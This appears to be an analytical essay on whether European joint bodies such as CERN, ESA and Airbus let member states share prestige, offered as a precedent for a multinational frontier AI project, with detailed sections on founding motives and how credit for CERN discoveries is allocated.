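# Pooled prestige in CERN, ESA and Airbus as a model for shared frontier AI

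## Status, prestige and the European joint bodies

After the Second World War, no European state on its own could match the United States or the Soviet Union in particle physics or spaceflight, and American firms came to dominate the market for large airliners. European governments responded by pooling money, staff and industry. Twelve of them founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954. French and German manufacturers formed Airbus in 1970 with their governments' backing, and the European Space Agency (ESA) followed in 1975. Eleven ESA members later joined the United States, Russia, Japan and Canada in the International Space Station.

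Pooled prestige is the prestige that member states share when a joint body succeeds. Each government can tell its voters and its rivals that the achievement is partly its own. Some policy writers want states to build advanced artificial intelligence together, and they cite CERN or Airbus as the precedent. A government that joined such a project would expect access to the technology, and it might also want prestige from helping to build it. The European bodies offer seventy years of evidence on whether joint projects can give their members that prestige.

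### Four terms

Status is a state's membership in a group, or its accepted rank within one, as other states see it, so a state cannot award status to itself. *Status in World Politics*, by Paul, Larson and Wohlforth, defines it as collective beliefs about where a state ranks on attributes that others value, such as wealth, military force, culture and diplomatic weight. Because status rests on belief, it may not match material strength. France got a permanent seat and a veto on the United Nations Security Council after 1945 because the existing great powers treated it as one of themselves, not because of its resources at the time. Scholars look for evidence of status in markers such as seats in elite groups, leading posts in international organisations, state visits and the number of embassies in a capital.

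Prestige is the admiration a state gains from a visible achievement, and it can raise the state's status. The political scientist Barnhart (2022) argues in *Emerging Technologies, Prestige Motivations and the Dynamics of International Competition* that a state has prestige when everyone believes that everyone else credits it with some admired quality. A secret feat therefore earns no prestige, however difficult it was. The feat must also be exclusive, and non-experts must be able to understand its significance.

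A positional good, such as first place in a race, is something whose value depends on rank, so one holder's gain is another's loss. A club good is something all members of a group enjoy and outsiders do not, like the swimming pool of a members' sports club. Status can behave as either. Drawing on the political scientist David Lake, Paul and colleagues point out that a new state can join the club of sovereign states without making statehood worth less to the others. They add that elite groups limit their membership, since a great-power club that included everyone would confer no status, and that members keep competing for rank after they join. Imperial Germany, for example, was already a great power when it began building a fleet to rival Britain's.

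A joint body produces some goods that its members share and others that only one member can have. A discovery at CERN is a club good, shared by the members but not by the rest of the world. The post of Director-General, however, goes to one person of one nationality, and a new laboratory stands in one place. Barnhart goes further and treats prestige itself as zero-sum, with each additional holder of an admired trait reducing its worth. On that view alone, twenty-five states would have very little to share from one discovery, but a state can compare itself with non-members as well as with its partners. Pooled prestige should therefore work better the more members compare themselves with the United States rather than with each other.

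### Why states seek status

Much of the recent work borrows from psychology. In *Status Seekers*, Larson and Shevchenko (2010) explain Chinese and Russian foreign policy after the Cold War with social identity theory, which holds that people want their own groups to compare well with others. A state unhappy with its standing has three strategies. It can adopt the values and practices of a higher-status group in the hope of admission (social mobility). It can try to equal or beat that group at whatever the group is admired for (social competition). Or it can seek esteem for something else that it already does well (social creativity). Membership in a European joint body could serve any of these strategies. It associated a state with respected countries, it funded machines that could compete with American ones, and it let members present peaceful cooperation as an achievement in itself.

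Rank also depends on a comparison group. Barnhart draws on the political scientist Jonathan Renshon, who treats pre-eminence as leadership within a status community, the set of states that a government regards as its competitors. She infers that states race for prestige when they are close together in the hierarchy. A spectacular feat by a much weaker state does not provoke the leader to respond, because it changes nobody's view of who leads. By the same reasoning, a French minister would watch Germany's share of a European project more closely than America's lead over both countries.

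A third line of work, on cost, includes Lilach Gilady's *The Price of Prestige*, which applies Thorstein Veblen's idea of conspicuous consumption to governments. The University of Toronto, where Gilady teaches, summarises the argument in terms of Veblen goods, for which demand rises with price. On this account, some states want flashy space programmes and weapons they cannot maintain partly because these are expensive. The aircraft carrier is a favourite example, since a single one greatly improves a country's image while adding little to its security.

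Gilady's account of peacekeeping bears more directly on joint bodies. In 1990, according to an Independent Institute review of her book, the three largest contributors of United Nations peacekeepers were Canada, Finland and Austria. By 2018 they were Ethiopia, Bangladesh and Rwanda. Gilady argues that taking part had become too cheap, and so no longer exclusive enough to keep the middle powers involved. If that is right, a shared project that admits every applicant for a token fee will do little for anyone's status, though it may still do good science.

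These theories have critics, and Paul and colleagues' own book includes chapters by two of them. William Thompson doubts that the study of status should extend beyond rivalry among the great powers, which is an awkward objection here because most of the states involved are small or middling. Lake asks whether authority would be the better concept. Jonathan Mercer, whom Barnhart cites, calls international prestige an illusion with little effect on influence. Mercer may be right that prestige brings little influence, but governments may still pursue it. That pursuit matters for the design of a joint project because it shapes what governments will pay for and what they will refuse to give up.

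### Cost, security and jobs

Governments also join expensive projects for reasons that are easy to mistake for a wish for status, most obviously cost. Shells and Pebbles' *CERN*, an essay by a historian of science, describes the laboratory's task as building the world's largest accelerator, which no European country was willing to finance alone. A government that cared only about cost would be content with access to the accelerator and would not mind much where it stood or who ran it.

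Prestige needs an audience and usually superiority, whereas a secret weapon still protects its owner and parity with a rival may be enough for security. Barnhart's main case is the American response to Sputnik, which the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. The satellite weighed 184 pounds and carried a simple radio transmitter whose battery died after three weeks. President Eisenhower concluded that it posed no additional threat to the United States. His administration nevertheless created a civilian space agency, NASA, alongside the military programme, and under his successor, John F. Kennedy, the country committed to a moon landing. At its height, spending on space and technology took more than 4 per cent of the federal budget. Kennedy told his advisers that being ahead scientifically had convinced nobody. His example was a costly instrument at Stanford that he had been assured was the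 best in the world, but he could not think what it was. It was a particle accelerator, which suggests that CERN's work is harder to turn into popular prestige than a rocket is.

Employment is the motive most difficult to separate from prestige, because a famous project brings both work and admiration to the same town. A minister interested only in jobs would prefer a large, dull contract to a small, celebrated one. Barnhart grants that security and prestige motives mix, and official speeches tend to mention all the motives together. The useful evidence comes from cases where they conflict, such as when a government pays extra for a visible role or gives up work to keep a title.

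### The four bodies

CERN takes its name from the French for the provisional council that planned the laboratory. Twelve states, including Britain, France, Italy, West Germany and Yugoslavia, signed its founding treaty in 1953, and the treaty entered into force on 29 September 1954. According to CERN's *Our Member States*, Yugoslavia left in 1961, and Spain left in 1969 and returned in 1983. CERN now has 25 members, and the United States and Japan are observers for its main accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider. It has never been part of the European Union or its predecessors.

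CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) confines the laboratory to research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character". It rules out work for military requirements and obliges CERN to make its results generally available. Each member state may send up to two delegates to the governing Council and has one vote. The Council decides ordinary business by simple majority, but it needs the votes of two-thirds of all members to appoint a Director-General and a unanimous vote to admit a new member. Staff may not take instructions from any government.

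Contributions to CERN follow national income. CERN set the total for 2026 at 1.23 billion Swiss francs, of which Germany pays 20.4 per cent, the United Kingdom 15.1 and France 13.0. Germany pays about 120 times as much as Estonia, though each has one vote. The members still make the major decisions themselves. Nikhef's *CERN Council plans for decision on new accelerator in 2028* (2026) reports that in May 2026 they asked CERN's management to prepare for a larger machine, including political support and funding for it.

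The European Space Agency (ESA) is an intergovernmental organisation with 23 member states. Like CERN, it is outside the EU, and its members include Britain, Norway and Switzerland. Each state has one vote on its Council, but members have more choice over what they fund than CERN's do. ESA's *Funding* describes two kinds of activity. Every member contributes to mandatory activities, chiefly the general budget and the science programme, in proportion to its national product. For optional programmes, such as Earth observation, navigation and launchers, each government chooses how much to contribute. Under ESA's convention (United Nations, 1983), members take part in an optional programme unless they formally declare that they will not. Mandatory activities account for only about 20 per cent of the budget, according to The Space Review, so most of the money depends on what individual governments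 want. In Bremen in November 2025, member states committed €22.3 billion, which ESA (2025) called the largest contributions in its history. They also gave the agency a clear mandate for non-aggressive defence uses of space, which CERN's treaty would not allow.

Airbus began in December 1970 as a *groupement d'intérêt économique*, a French legal form that lets firms run a common business while remaining separate. France's Aérospatiale and Germany's Deutsche Airbus each held half. Spain's CASA joined in 1971 with a small stake, and British Aerospace took 20 per cent in 1979. The partner firms built their own sections of each aircraft, and governments lent much of the development money, to be repaid from sales. In 2001 Airbus became a single company. Its parent today, Airbus SE, is registered in the Netherlands and publicly traded. The French and German states own roughly 11 per cent each and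 Spain about 4 per cent, private investors hold most of the rest, and a board of directors runs the business.

The International Space Station has no organisation of its own with members and a budget. It is based on an agreement that fifteen governments signed in January 1998: the United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and eleven members of ESA, which together count as one European partner. The first module went into orbit that November. Each partner pays for and owns the parts it supplies, and Europe funds its share through ESA's optional programmes. The partners' space agencies seek consensus, with NASA in the leading role. The European states are junior partners, as their contribution is small compared with that of the United States. ESA expects use of the station to end in 2030.

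Each body's legal form determines what its members can claim. CERN is a laboratory established by treaty. Its members all support the same basic programme, and the results are shared with the whole world, so the members are left to divide mostly credit, along with posts and the site. ESA is also an intergovernmental organisation, but it works largely through contracts with industry, and a government can buy a bigger part in the missions it cares about. A company like Airbus sells a product in competition with others. Influence in it depends on shareholdings and industrial weight, so a country without a stake or a factory has little to claim.

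### A shared frontier AI project

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A shared frontier AI project would be a body through which several states jointly fund, govern or build such models. Stix (2021), surveying the EU's AI initiatives, listed a "CERN for AI" among existing proposals for a European laboratory and suggested that CERN could serve as a model for joint work on a similar scale. Such a project could take various legal forms. A treaty laboratory that published everything would be poorly suited to models of military value, and a company would have to support itself commercially.

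Today a few companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, build the leading models, so most governments have no national frontier programme to lose. Membership would benefit them by any measure, though a small share in a large project might not feel like a gain. The choice is harder for a state that has a programme, or could soon have one, and whose partners ask it to give the programme up for a place in the joint body. Guaranteed access to the joint body's models could replace the use of its own, and contracts could replace some of the jobs. The state could accept the bargain if membership also replaced the prestige of a national programme. Otherwise it would have reason to keep some national capability in reserve in case the joint body failed, shut it out or gave it too little credit. If enough states did this, the joint body would add another frontier developer without reducing the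 number of national ones.

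## Pooled prestige and the motives of the founders

The argument for pooled prestige has four premises and a conclusion:

1. States want status.
2. Some achievements that would bring status are beyond the reach of any one of them.
3. A joint achievement earns prestige.
4. Each member can claim that prestige as its own without using it up.
5. Membership in a joint body can therefore satisfy the wish for status.

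All four premises can be tested against evidence. Members do make the claims that the argument requires. CERN's *United Kingdom*, a page about British membership, describes CERN as the UK's national laboratory for particle physics, and Estonia could make the same claim. The founding years show what governments wanted and could afford, but not whether members can share credit in this way without reducing its value, because members then had little credit to share.

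The conclusion is weaker than it may appear, because membership could satisfy governments' wish for status even if none of them joined for that reason. Prestige explains why the joint bodies exist only if it changed what governments did.

### The price of the biggest machine

The physicist Lew Kowarski, one of CERN's planners, traced the need for new equipment to 1947, when an accelerator in California began to produce discoveries (*An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN*, 1961). No European government was willing to pay for such a machine alone, and only Britain could have aspired to a powerful one by itself, according to the historian John Krige's *The “Problem of Evil” and Postwar Scientific Cooperation in Europe*. *The past, present and future of UK* (2024), an article from Britain's research facilities council, STFC, says British nuclear physicists were sceptical of the joint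 laboratory at first because Britain was already running some high-energy accelerators and planning others. Britain gave money to the provisional organisation of 1952 but took part as an observer.

The price depended on what the founders chose to build. In May 1951 a board of scientific consultants met at UNESCO and suggested an accelerator second to none in the world, along with a smaller machine that would let experiments start early. The only instruction to the team designing the large accelerator was to explore whether it could build the biggest in the world. By 1953 the planners expected the laboratory to cost 130 million Swiss francs over seven years. Kowarski thought the French physicist Pierre Auger had made the project almost irresistible by insisting on maximum size and novelty.

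A machine of that size had scientific value, since higher energies let physicists produce particles they could not otherwise study. But governments that wanted only to train physicists and do respectable research could have managed with a smaller one. Most members could not achieve the founders' goal alone, partly because the founders had defined it as equalling or beating the Americans. The wish for rank therefore helped create the cost that made pooling necessary.

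### Who wanted CERN, and why

The first public proposal came in December 1949, at a European cultural conference in Lausanne. Raoul Dautry, the administrator of France's atomic energy commission, read out a message from the physicist Louis de Broglie. De Broglie proposed a laboratory outside and above the framework of the participating nations, with more money than any national laboratory had. He named no rival and did not mention nuclear physics. He argued that cooperation would be easier in science than elsewhere because material and national interests counted for less there, and that a joint centre would symbolise the pooling of Europe's energies. A press report of the time, *An Atom Institute Urged for Europe*, described the conference's aim as replacing competing national outlooks with a single European one. This aim was quite different from offering each nation a share of the prestige.

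The physicists had more practical worries. According to CERN's own history, they hoped that accelerators like the American ones would stop European scientists leaving for the United States. They chose Felix Bloch, a Swiss-American Nobel laureate from Stanford, as the first Director-General, which brought one eminent emigrant back. Emigration weakens a country's research even if nobody notices it. It also hurts the country's prestige, because it shows publicly that the people best able to judge its laboratories would rather work elsewhere. Capability and prestige are therefore hard to separate here.

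American support came in June 1950, when the physicist Isidor Rabi, a US delegate to a UNESCO conference in Florence, proposed regional research centres in Europe. His model was Brookhaven, a laboratory near New York that nine universities ran together, but in Europe governments would take the universities' place. Krige (Physics Today, 2004) interprets the proposal as an act of American foreign policy. Rabi had authorisation from the State Department, and European physicists took his speech as a sign that Washington would not obstruct them.

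Krige finds several American interests in the plan. Radar, the atomic bomb, jet aircraft and penicillin had all drawn on foreign discoveries, so the United States stood to benefit from strong basic research in Europe. President Truman had just backed the hydrogen bomb, which was about to draw American physicists back into weapons work. An open laboratory would also let American visitors get a sense of what scientists from other countries, including the Soviet Union, could do.

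West Germany mattered most. Allied law still barred its scientists from applied nuclear physics, and it did not yet belong to UNESCO, but Rabi named it as a potential member of the laboratory. The United States wanted German industry and science to recover as a defence against communism, but within European institutions that would limit West Germany's freedom to rearm. The French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, had proposed the same approach for coal and steel a month earlier. In Krige's account, a laboratory with accelerators but no reactor revived German physics while confining it to peaceful work.

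Schopper (2005), a former Director-General of CERN, objected to this account in *Cern's Early History Revisited*, arguing that Rabi had essentially summarised two earlier European initiatives. One came from physicists, including Auger and the Italian Edoardo Amaldi, who believed that Europe could compete in nuclear physics only if its countries joined forces. The other came from politicians around the Swiss writer Denis de Rougemont, who wanted a place where scientists from all over Europe could work together in peace. Rabi said that he bowed out once UNESCO had adopted the resolution, "since this was to be a European affair". Schopper added that Rabi also had a personal motive, because he saw CERN as a peaceful compensation for the atomic bomb.

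Krige (2005), in *CERN's Early History Revisited*, replied that he had not been trying to assign credit. He wanted to show that Rabi had a foreign policy agenda, above all to restore West German physics to respectability. He noted that French scientists were promoting a laboratory with a reactor, which would have excluded Germany.

Schopper is right about the order of events, since the Lausanne conference came six months before Florence and Kowarski describes private talks among physicists and diplomats before that. Krige's point still holds, because it concerns what the Americans wanted, not who had the idea first. Neither man treats national prestige as a central motive. The closest motive is the physicists' wish to compete, which they framed as a contest between Europe and the United States, the comparison that best suits pooled prestige.

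### Interests by other means

In a 2003 essay, Krige called scientific collaboration "the pursuit of one's interests by other means". *Continuity and Change in the Politics of European Scientific Collaboration* (Hallonsten, 2012) takes that essay as a starting point. On this view, a government joins a common laboratory to pursue an aim of its own that it cannot reach alone, and it bargains hard over the terms. *The Other Europe of Big Science* (Cramer, 2020) found the same behaviour in the founding of two later X-ray facilities, at Grenoble and Hamburg, where governments haggled over sites, payments and votes.

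CERN's founders wanted different things from the laboratory, as we would expect if Krige is right. Switzerland is the clearest case. The United States and others had criticised Swiss neutrality as a cover for trade with Nazi Germany and then with communist countries. *The Coproduction of Neutral Science and Neutral State in Cold War Europe* (Strasser 2009) describes how the Swiss government used CERN to repair that reputation. The government insisted that the laboratory have no secrets and no military purpose, and that eastern European states be free to join. Some Swiss physicists expected their country's industry to sell the laboratory more equipment than the government would pay in contributions. But the foreign minister, Max Petitpierre, put Switzerland's standing as a neutral ahead of these contracts and was prepared to give up hosting CERN if it became an organisation of the Western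 bloc.

Britain was wary of European integration, so it proposed opening CERN to the Commonwealth and the United States. It persuaded the other delegations to drop the word "European" from the description of possible members, and only Switzerland voted against the change. France found the compromise, under which any country could apply and any existing member could veto the application. Swiss diplomats later cited the meetings of Russian and American scientists at CERN to illustrate their country's neutrality.

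West Germany gained admission to a respected group, which Larson and Shevchenko would call social mobility, but it did not gain equal rank. Large contributors generally expected senior posts if they had qualified candidates, but the first group of division leaders included no German. CERN officials told the physicist Werner Heisenberg that the German applicants had not been among the best. He did not believe them, and Krige agrees with him, arguing that wartime resentment had shaped the appointments. Bloch admitted privately that he could hardly support a German for the top administrative post unless he was sure the candidate had no compromising political past.

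The founders of the European Southern Observatory, a joint astronomy organisation, had similar reservations. When France ran short of money in 1958, West Germany offered to raise its share of the costs from a third to 49 per cent. The Ford Foundation, an American charity, then promised $1 million towards the main telescope, and one of its officials spent a year persuading France to join. Krige sees this as an effort to balance Germany, although French money would also reduce the other members' costs.

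The benefit to Switzerland and West Germany came from being accepted as members, before CERN had achieved anything. Membership can therefore raise a state's status without any pooled prestige. This gain matters most to a state whose standing is in doubt, and Britain's was not. Krige's phrase covers all these motives, which weakens it as an explanation. Prestige is itself an interest, so a government seeking prestige would fit his description as well as one seeking contracts.

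### Rockets and airliners

European cooperation in space began with two separate bodies. Auger and Amaldi started discussing a space equivalent of CERN in February 1959, sixteen months after Sputnik. Their efforts led to the European Space Research Organisation (ESRO), which built scientific satellites. The European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO), formed to build a rocket, owed more to a British embarrassment than to their efforts.

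In 1960 Britain cancelled Blue Streak, a missile on which it had already spent £60 million. *National prestige and in(ter)dependence* (Butler, 2016) traces the argument inside the government over what to do with it. The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, asked officials for a plan that would recover some value from the money, limit the disruption to industry, preserve technical skills, and reassure Australia, where Britain tested its rockets. He also wanted a chance to play a leading part in any NATO missile work in Europe, the only one of these aims that comes close to a wish for status.

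Prestige entered the debate soon afterwards, and officials disagreed about what it was. The Foreign Office held that scientific achievement gave British diplomacy more influence. "Otto" Clarke of the Treasury replied that a launcher and satellite would need £90 million to £100 million of new money, and that a project which visibly strained the country's resources could damage its prestige. The chairman of the committee told Macmillan that judging such factors was "like trying to do a calculation in imponderables". Officials at the Ministry of Aviation were instead concerned about relying on American launchers, which the United States might one day stop supplying.

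The aviation minister, Peter Thorneycroft, then tried to find partners for a European rocket with Blue Streak as its first stage. At a conference in Strasbourg in early 1961, he obtained the cabinet's permission to raise Britain's share of the cost from 25 to 40 per cent, so that others would pay less. Blue Streak was costing about £1 million a month while the talks continued, and skilled jobs depended on it, so Britain may have had reasons other than status to pay extra for a leading role. Krige and another historian, Andrea Ludwig, think that Macmillan mainly wanted to smooth Britain's entry to the European Communities, the forerunners of the EU. Butler gives more weight to domestic politics. By April 1961 Macmillan was worried that Britain could not go on hawking the rocket around Europe "without becoming slightly ridiculous". Among the partners, France wanted technical information from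 Blue Streak that would save money on its missiles.

Energy Daily's *Fifty years of European cooperation in space* (2014), which reproduces an ESA text, gives three reasons for the creation of a single agency in 1975: ELDO's rocket had failed, ESRO was short of money, and there was a turn towards closer work with NASA. Governments had already agreed two package deals. According to ESA's *A history of the European Space Agency*, these deals led to ESA's mix of compulsory and optional programmes, and they included the Ariane launcher and Spacelab, a laboratory to fly on the American Space Shuttle. France was the main backer of Ariane and West Germany of Spacelab. Each could point to a large project as chiefly its own, so ESA divided some of its prestige among its members from the beginning.

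Commercial motives are enough to explain most of what happened with Airbus. Britain, France and West Germany agreed in 1967 to develop the A300, a large airliner for short routes, because no European manufacturer could easily bear alone the cost and risk of competing with the American firms. Britain withdrew in 1969 because it doubted that the aircraft would sell, even though it had applied to join the European Communities two years earlier and had reason to look like a good partner. The British manufacturer Hawker Siddeley stayed on without its government to build the wings, which suggests that the business case could attract a firm by itself. National pride may have helped to keep France and West Germany in the project, but so would jobs and the wish for an aircraft industry independent of the United States. An airliner earns little admiration unless airlines buy it, so a government that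 wanted prestige from Airbus would have made much the same choices as one that wanted sales.

### CERN as a founding myth

CERN's large accelerator began work in November 1959 and was briefly the most powerful in the world. John Adams, the British engineer who led its construction, had a bottle of vodka with instructions to drink it once the machine beat the record of the Soviet laboratory at Dubna. STFC reproduces a photograph of him holding the empty bottle. Physicists clearly admired the joint achievement, and Auger and Amaldi were by then using CERN's reputation to promote its counterpart in space. Kennedy's difficulty in remembering the Stanford accelerator suggests that prestige with the wider public took longer.

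The EU later adopted this success as part of its own history. In 2016 Carlos Moedas, then EU research commissioner, traced modern science diplomacy among European nations to the founding of CERN. The historian writing in Shells and Pebbles calls this a foundational myth. European scientists had already organised joint observations of the transits of Venus in the eighteenth century. Seven of CERN's twelve founding states did not belong to the six-member European Coal and Steel Community, the EU's earliest forerunner, and the two organisations had no formal cooperation until the 1990s. The EU's diplomatic service has nevertheless used a picture of CERN's desk at the United Nations on its website. More recently, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen proposed a European AI research council that would pool resources as CERN does, according to science-diplomacy.eu's *How to lobby for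 large international science projects*.

Politicians do not usually trace their institutions' origins to an obscure laboratory, so the myth is good evidence that a joint achievement can earn prestige outside physics. It also complicates the idea of prestige as a club good, because members of a joint body cannot stop others from benefiting from its reputation. The EU did not found CERN, yet it benefits from the association, and its version of the story tends to omit the parts played by Switzerland, Norway and the United States.

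### How much prestige explains

Prestige influenced the ambition of the projects and the terms of membership more than the decision to create them. If the founders had cared nothing for prestige, most of these bodies would probably still exist in some form. European physicists would still have needed an accelerator, and the French and American governments would have wanted West Germany inside a common institution. Britain would still have had an unwanted missile, and aircraft makers would have needed partners to share their costs. But CERN's first large machine might have been smaller, and Switzerland would have had less reason to fight over the terms of membership.

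Britain is the most relevant example for a state that already has a strong programme of its own. Britain hesitated over CERN and left the Airbus project before the company existed. It campaigned hardest for ELDO, where its own rocket was to be the first stage, but from 1966 it threatened to leave almost every year. None of this required Britain to give up much national capability. As Hallonsten notes, governments created CERN to complement their national programmes, so Britain could join without closing any of its accelerators.

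## Who gets the credit for discoveries made at CERN

In July 2012, two experiments at CERN's Large Hadron Collider announced that they had found the Higgs boson, a particle that theorists had predicted in 1964. The experiments, ATLAS and CMS, are separate collaborations of universities and laboratories, and each built its own detector on the same accelerator. ATLAS has more than 6,000 active members, over 2,500 of whom are authors, according to *ATLAS Qualification Interface Refactoring Strategy* (2025), and CMS (2026) also puts its membership at more than 6,000. A state that wants to claim part of a discovery made by so many people needs a record that its scientists took part. The main public record is the list of authors on each paper.

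### Who signs the papers

In many sciences, the order of names on a paper shows who did most of the work, but ATLAS and CMS list names alphabetically. ATLAS's *Joint ECFA-ApPEC-NuPECC Working Group Recognition of Individuals* (2020), a reply to a European inquiry into how large experiments recognise individuals, explains that each result depends on people who built the detector, calibrated it, wrote its software, simulated collisions and analysed the data. ATLAS therefore treats all its members as "equal shareholders" of the data and prints its full author list on every physics paper. In 2019 it considered letting small groups publish some technical papers under their own names. The physicists who reviewed the idea advised against it, partly because they expected disputes over who belonged on each list.

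A place on the author list requires work from the researcher and usually money from their institute. Under the constitution of CMS (2015), authors are physicists, doctoral students and some engineers who belong to a member institute, have been members for at least a year, and give the experiment a significant part of their working time. CMS's *Authorship* also requires six months of service work, or four for people who registered after 1 July 2025, which covers technical tasks and shifts running the detector. The institute must contribute to running costs for each of its authors except doctoral students, so a country with more names on the list generally pays more. ATLAS similarly requires newcomers to do a qualification task, which their local team leader selects.

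People who leave either collaboration normally keep signing its papers for another year. CMS extends this right to members who have died. CMS members who retire or leave the field can sign for up to four more years if they joined before 2010, when CMS published its first physics results. These members had spent years building the detector before there was anything to publish.

Author lists show countries only in the institutes' addresses and do not give citizenship, so the work of an Italian employed in Hamburg counts for Germany. CMS groups its authors by institute and orders the institutes by country. The Yerevan Physics Institute in Armenia usually comes first, which physicists know is because the order is alphabetical.

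The ATLAS and CMS collaborations combined their data in 2015 to measure the mass of the Higgs boson to within 0.25 per cent. Their paper had 5,154 authors, then a record. Physics Today's *First joint ATLAS and CMS paper sets record with 5154 authors* (2015) reports that 9 of the paper's 33 pages covered the experiment and the data, and the rest listed the contributors. Both teams named everyone because they saw no fair way to split the credit. Other physicists cite the paper as "Aad et al.", after the contributor whose name comes first alphabetically.

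This system suits pooled prestige well because the author list doesn't show whether a country's physicists had the decisive idea or tested cables. Every participating government can say that its scientists helped to measure the Higgs boson, and its partners have no ranking of contributions they could use to belittle the claim. A country whose physicists did more than their share is at a disadvantage because it can't use the paper to prove this. A state that closed a leading national programme to join such a body would face the same disadvantage.

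### Full and fractional counting

Anyone can still count the authors' addresses and turn them into a national score, commonly in one of two ways. Full counting gives a country one whole paper whenever at least one author works there. Fractional counting divides each paper equally among its authors and adds up each country's shares.

Suppose that a country supplies 3 per cent of the authors, which would have been about 155 people on the 2015 paper. The two methods give it very different scores:

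| Output | Full count | Fractional count |
|---|---|---|
| One joint paper | 1 | 0.03 |
| 100 joint papers | 100 | 3 |
| 100 joint papers, after new members lengthen the list by a tenth | 100 | 2.7 |
| Three papers by the country's own physicists alone | 3 | 3 |

Under full counting, if a paper has authors from forty countries, each country can report a whole paper. The credit behaves as a club good, because new members can join the experiment without lowering existing members' scores. Fractional counting divides one paper's credit among its authors, which makes the credit a rival good, because each new author reduces everyone else's share. A government that wants to advertise its membership will prefer full counting.

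The gap is larger still for very small participants. *ARMENIA*, a table from KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, covers the university's joint publications with Armenia. By full counting, it shows 379 particle physics papers, all with more than 200 authors. Fractional counting, which KTH also divides by subject, reduces this to 1.03. Individual publication records grow in the same way. *Calibrated Fair Measures of Measure* (Tawfik, 2018) describes an experimental physicist who joined CMS in autumn 2011 and went from 2 papers to 149 in about 15 months.

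Some institutions have responded by giving such papers no credit. In *Individual recognition*, Yacoob (2015) recounts what happened after he set up an ATLAS group at South Africa's University of KwaZulu-Natal. The university judged research by the government subsidy it attracted, and the government paid nothing for papers with more than 100 authors. While the university invited him to give public lectures on the Higgs boson, its managers asked him three years running to agree that his publications had no value. When he refused, the university disciplined him for insubordination, though it later agreed to clear his record. Times Higher Education likewise left papers with more than 1,000 authors out of its world university rankings in 2015.

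Fractional counting is more realistic than either extreme, but it doesn't measure what each person contributed. Thelwall (2019), in *Large publishing consortia produce higher citation impact research*, concludes that evaluators cannot identify individual contributions from the huge alphabetical author lists in physics and astronomy. A country with 3 per cent of the authors may have supplied 10 per cent of the important ideas, or none. Few voters will see these counts, so surveys are a better guide to whether they credit their own country or Europe.

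### Posts, talks and internal notes

Physicists still need to know whom to hire and promote, so the collaborations recognise individuals in other ways. The most visible post is spokesperson, who leads the experiment and represents it to CERN, other physicists and the public. In CMS, a board of representatives from the member institutes elects the spokesperson, and governments have no vote. Anadi Canepa holds the post until August 2028. Coordinators of broad areas rank next, followed by conveners, who run the groups that analyse particular kinds of data.

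The European inquiry asked whether the experiments shared such posts equally between countries. ATLAS replied that it paid some attention to demographic diversity when choosing conveners and drawing up election shortlists, but that excellence came first. It admitted that it could not easily track its many lower-level posts. CMS said that its procedures were two decades old and that a task force was reviewing them.

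The alphabetical author list doesn't show the differences between large and small national contributors, but the CMS collaboration recognised them when it allocated representation on its management board. In 2015 France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, Britain and the United States each counted as a separate region with its own representation. Twelve other countries with full or associate membership of CERN, from Austria to Turkey, made up a single region. Ukraine was in another, together with Russia, Belarus and three other states.

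Conference talks matter because one person presents everyone's result. A CMS committee chooses speakers and aims to distribute talks equitably. It shares the number of talks given by each person, institute and country with the collaboration and reports these figures to the board. ATLAS ranks candidates by their contributions, nominations from senior colleagues and the time since their last talk. Since September 2020, its members have also been able to volunteer for particular conferences.

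The most exact record of who did an analysis is in the internal notes that accompany each paper. In these notes, ATLAS names the analysis team and describes its members' contributions. Physicists can draw on the notes for references and job applications, but outsiders cannot read them. CMS also keeps its notes private, because it worries that competitors could take its ideas and that publishing the notes would favour people who write them over people who are busy keeping the detector running.

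These arrangements let individuals build careers but give states little to advertise. A hiring committee can learn from a reference letter that a physicist from Lisbon solved a hard problem, but the Portuguese government could not easily turn that into prestige, because few people outside the field would ever hear of it.

### Two Nobel Prizes

Collective credit does not extend to the Nobel Prize in Physics. At most three people can share the prize, and the Swedish academy that awards it has never given it to an organisation.

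The 1984 Nobel Prize in Physics went to Carlo Rubbia, an Italian physicist, and Simon van der Meer, a Dutch engineer, for their part in discovering the W and Z particles at CERN the year before. Rubbia had persuaded CERN to convert an existing accelerator to collide protons with antiprotons, and he led UA1, one of the two experiments that found the particles. Van der Meer had invented the method of concentrating antiprotons into a beam dense enough to use. More than a hundred physicists worked on UA1 alone. Pierre Darriulat, the French leader of the other experiment, UA2, did not share the prize. All the member states had paid for the accelerator, but only Italy and the Netherlands gained a laureate.

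The experiments that discovered the Higgs boson, ATLAS and CMS, did not share the Nobel Prize that followed. The 2013 physics prize went to François Englert of Belgium and Peter Higgs of Britain for the theory they had published in 1964, and the citation mentioned that the two experiments had confirmed it. Only two of the six theorists who had published the idea that year received the prize. Another of the six, Robert Brout, had died in 2011 and was ineligible because the prize is not awarded posthumously.

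*Collective credit allocation in science* (Shen and Barabási, 2014) describes a method for identifying which co-authors other scientists credit most for a joint paper. The method takes all the articles that cite the paper and examines what else they cite. An author who also wrote many of these other works gets a larger share of the credit, because the field evidently regards the paper as part of that person's research. The method identified the laureates in 51 of 63 prize-winning papers with several authors. But if two people have published everything on a subject together, it gives them equal shares. Thousands of ATLAS members sign the same papers year after year, so citations to those papers offer little basis for choosing two or three members.

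The public understands a Nobel Prize, which goes to a person whose nationality anyone can look up. The prize for the Higgs boson went to two theorists who had done their work in Brussels and Edinburgh without CERN's accelerators. Belgium and Britain could each celebrate a laureate as well as their membership of CERN, while Germany, which pays the largest contribution, could celebrate only its membership.

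### The Russian and Belarusian institutes

The author lists became a political problem after Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Russia was an observer on CERN's Council, not a member, and about 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia worked on CERN's projects. CERN suspended Russia's observer status on 8 March. According to *Beyond a Year of Sanctions in Science* (2023), the large experiments stopped sending papers to journals because their members could not agree whether to list Russian institutes alongside their own.

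The suspension of publishing lasted until February 2023. Board members of the four large collaborations at the accelerator voted on three options. The one that won the most support, reproduced in *Author list in publications* (Parsamyan and Tessarotto, 2023), would let scientists at Russian and Belarusian institutes continue to sign with their names and personal identification numbers. Papers would replace the name of the institute with "Affiliated with an institute covered by a cooperation agreement with CERN", and would use a similar phrase for the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, near Moscow, which is formally an international laboratory. They would no longer acknowledge Russian and Belarusian funding agencies. Journals would receive the full addresses in confidence, and an institute could request a certificate confirming its contribution.

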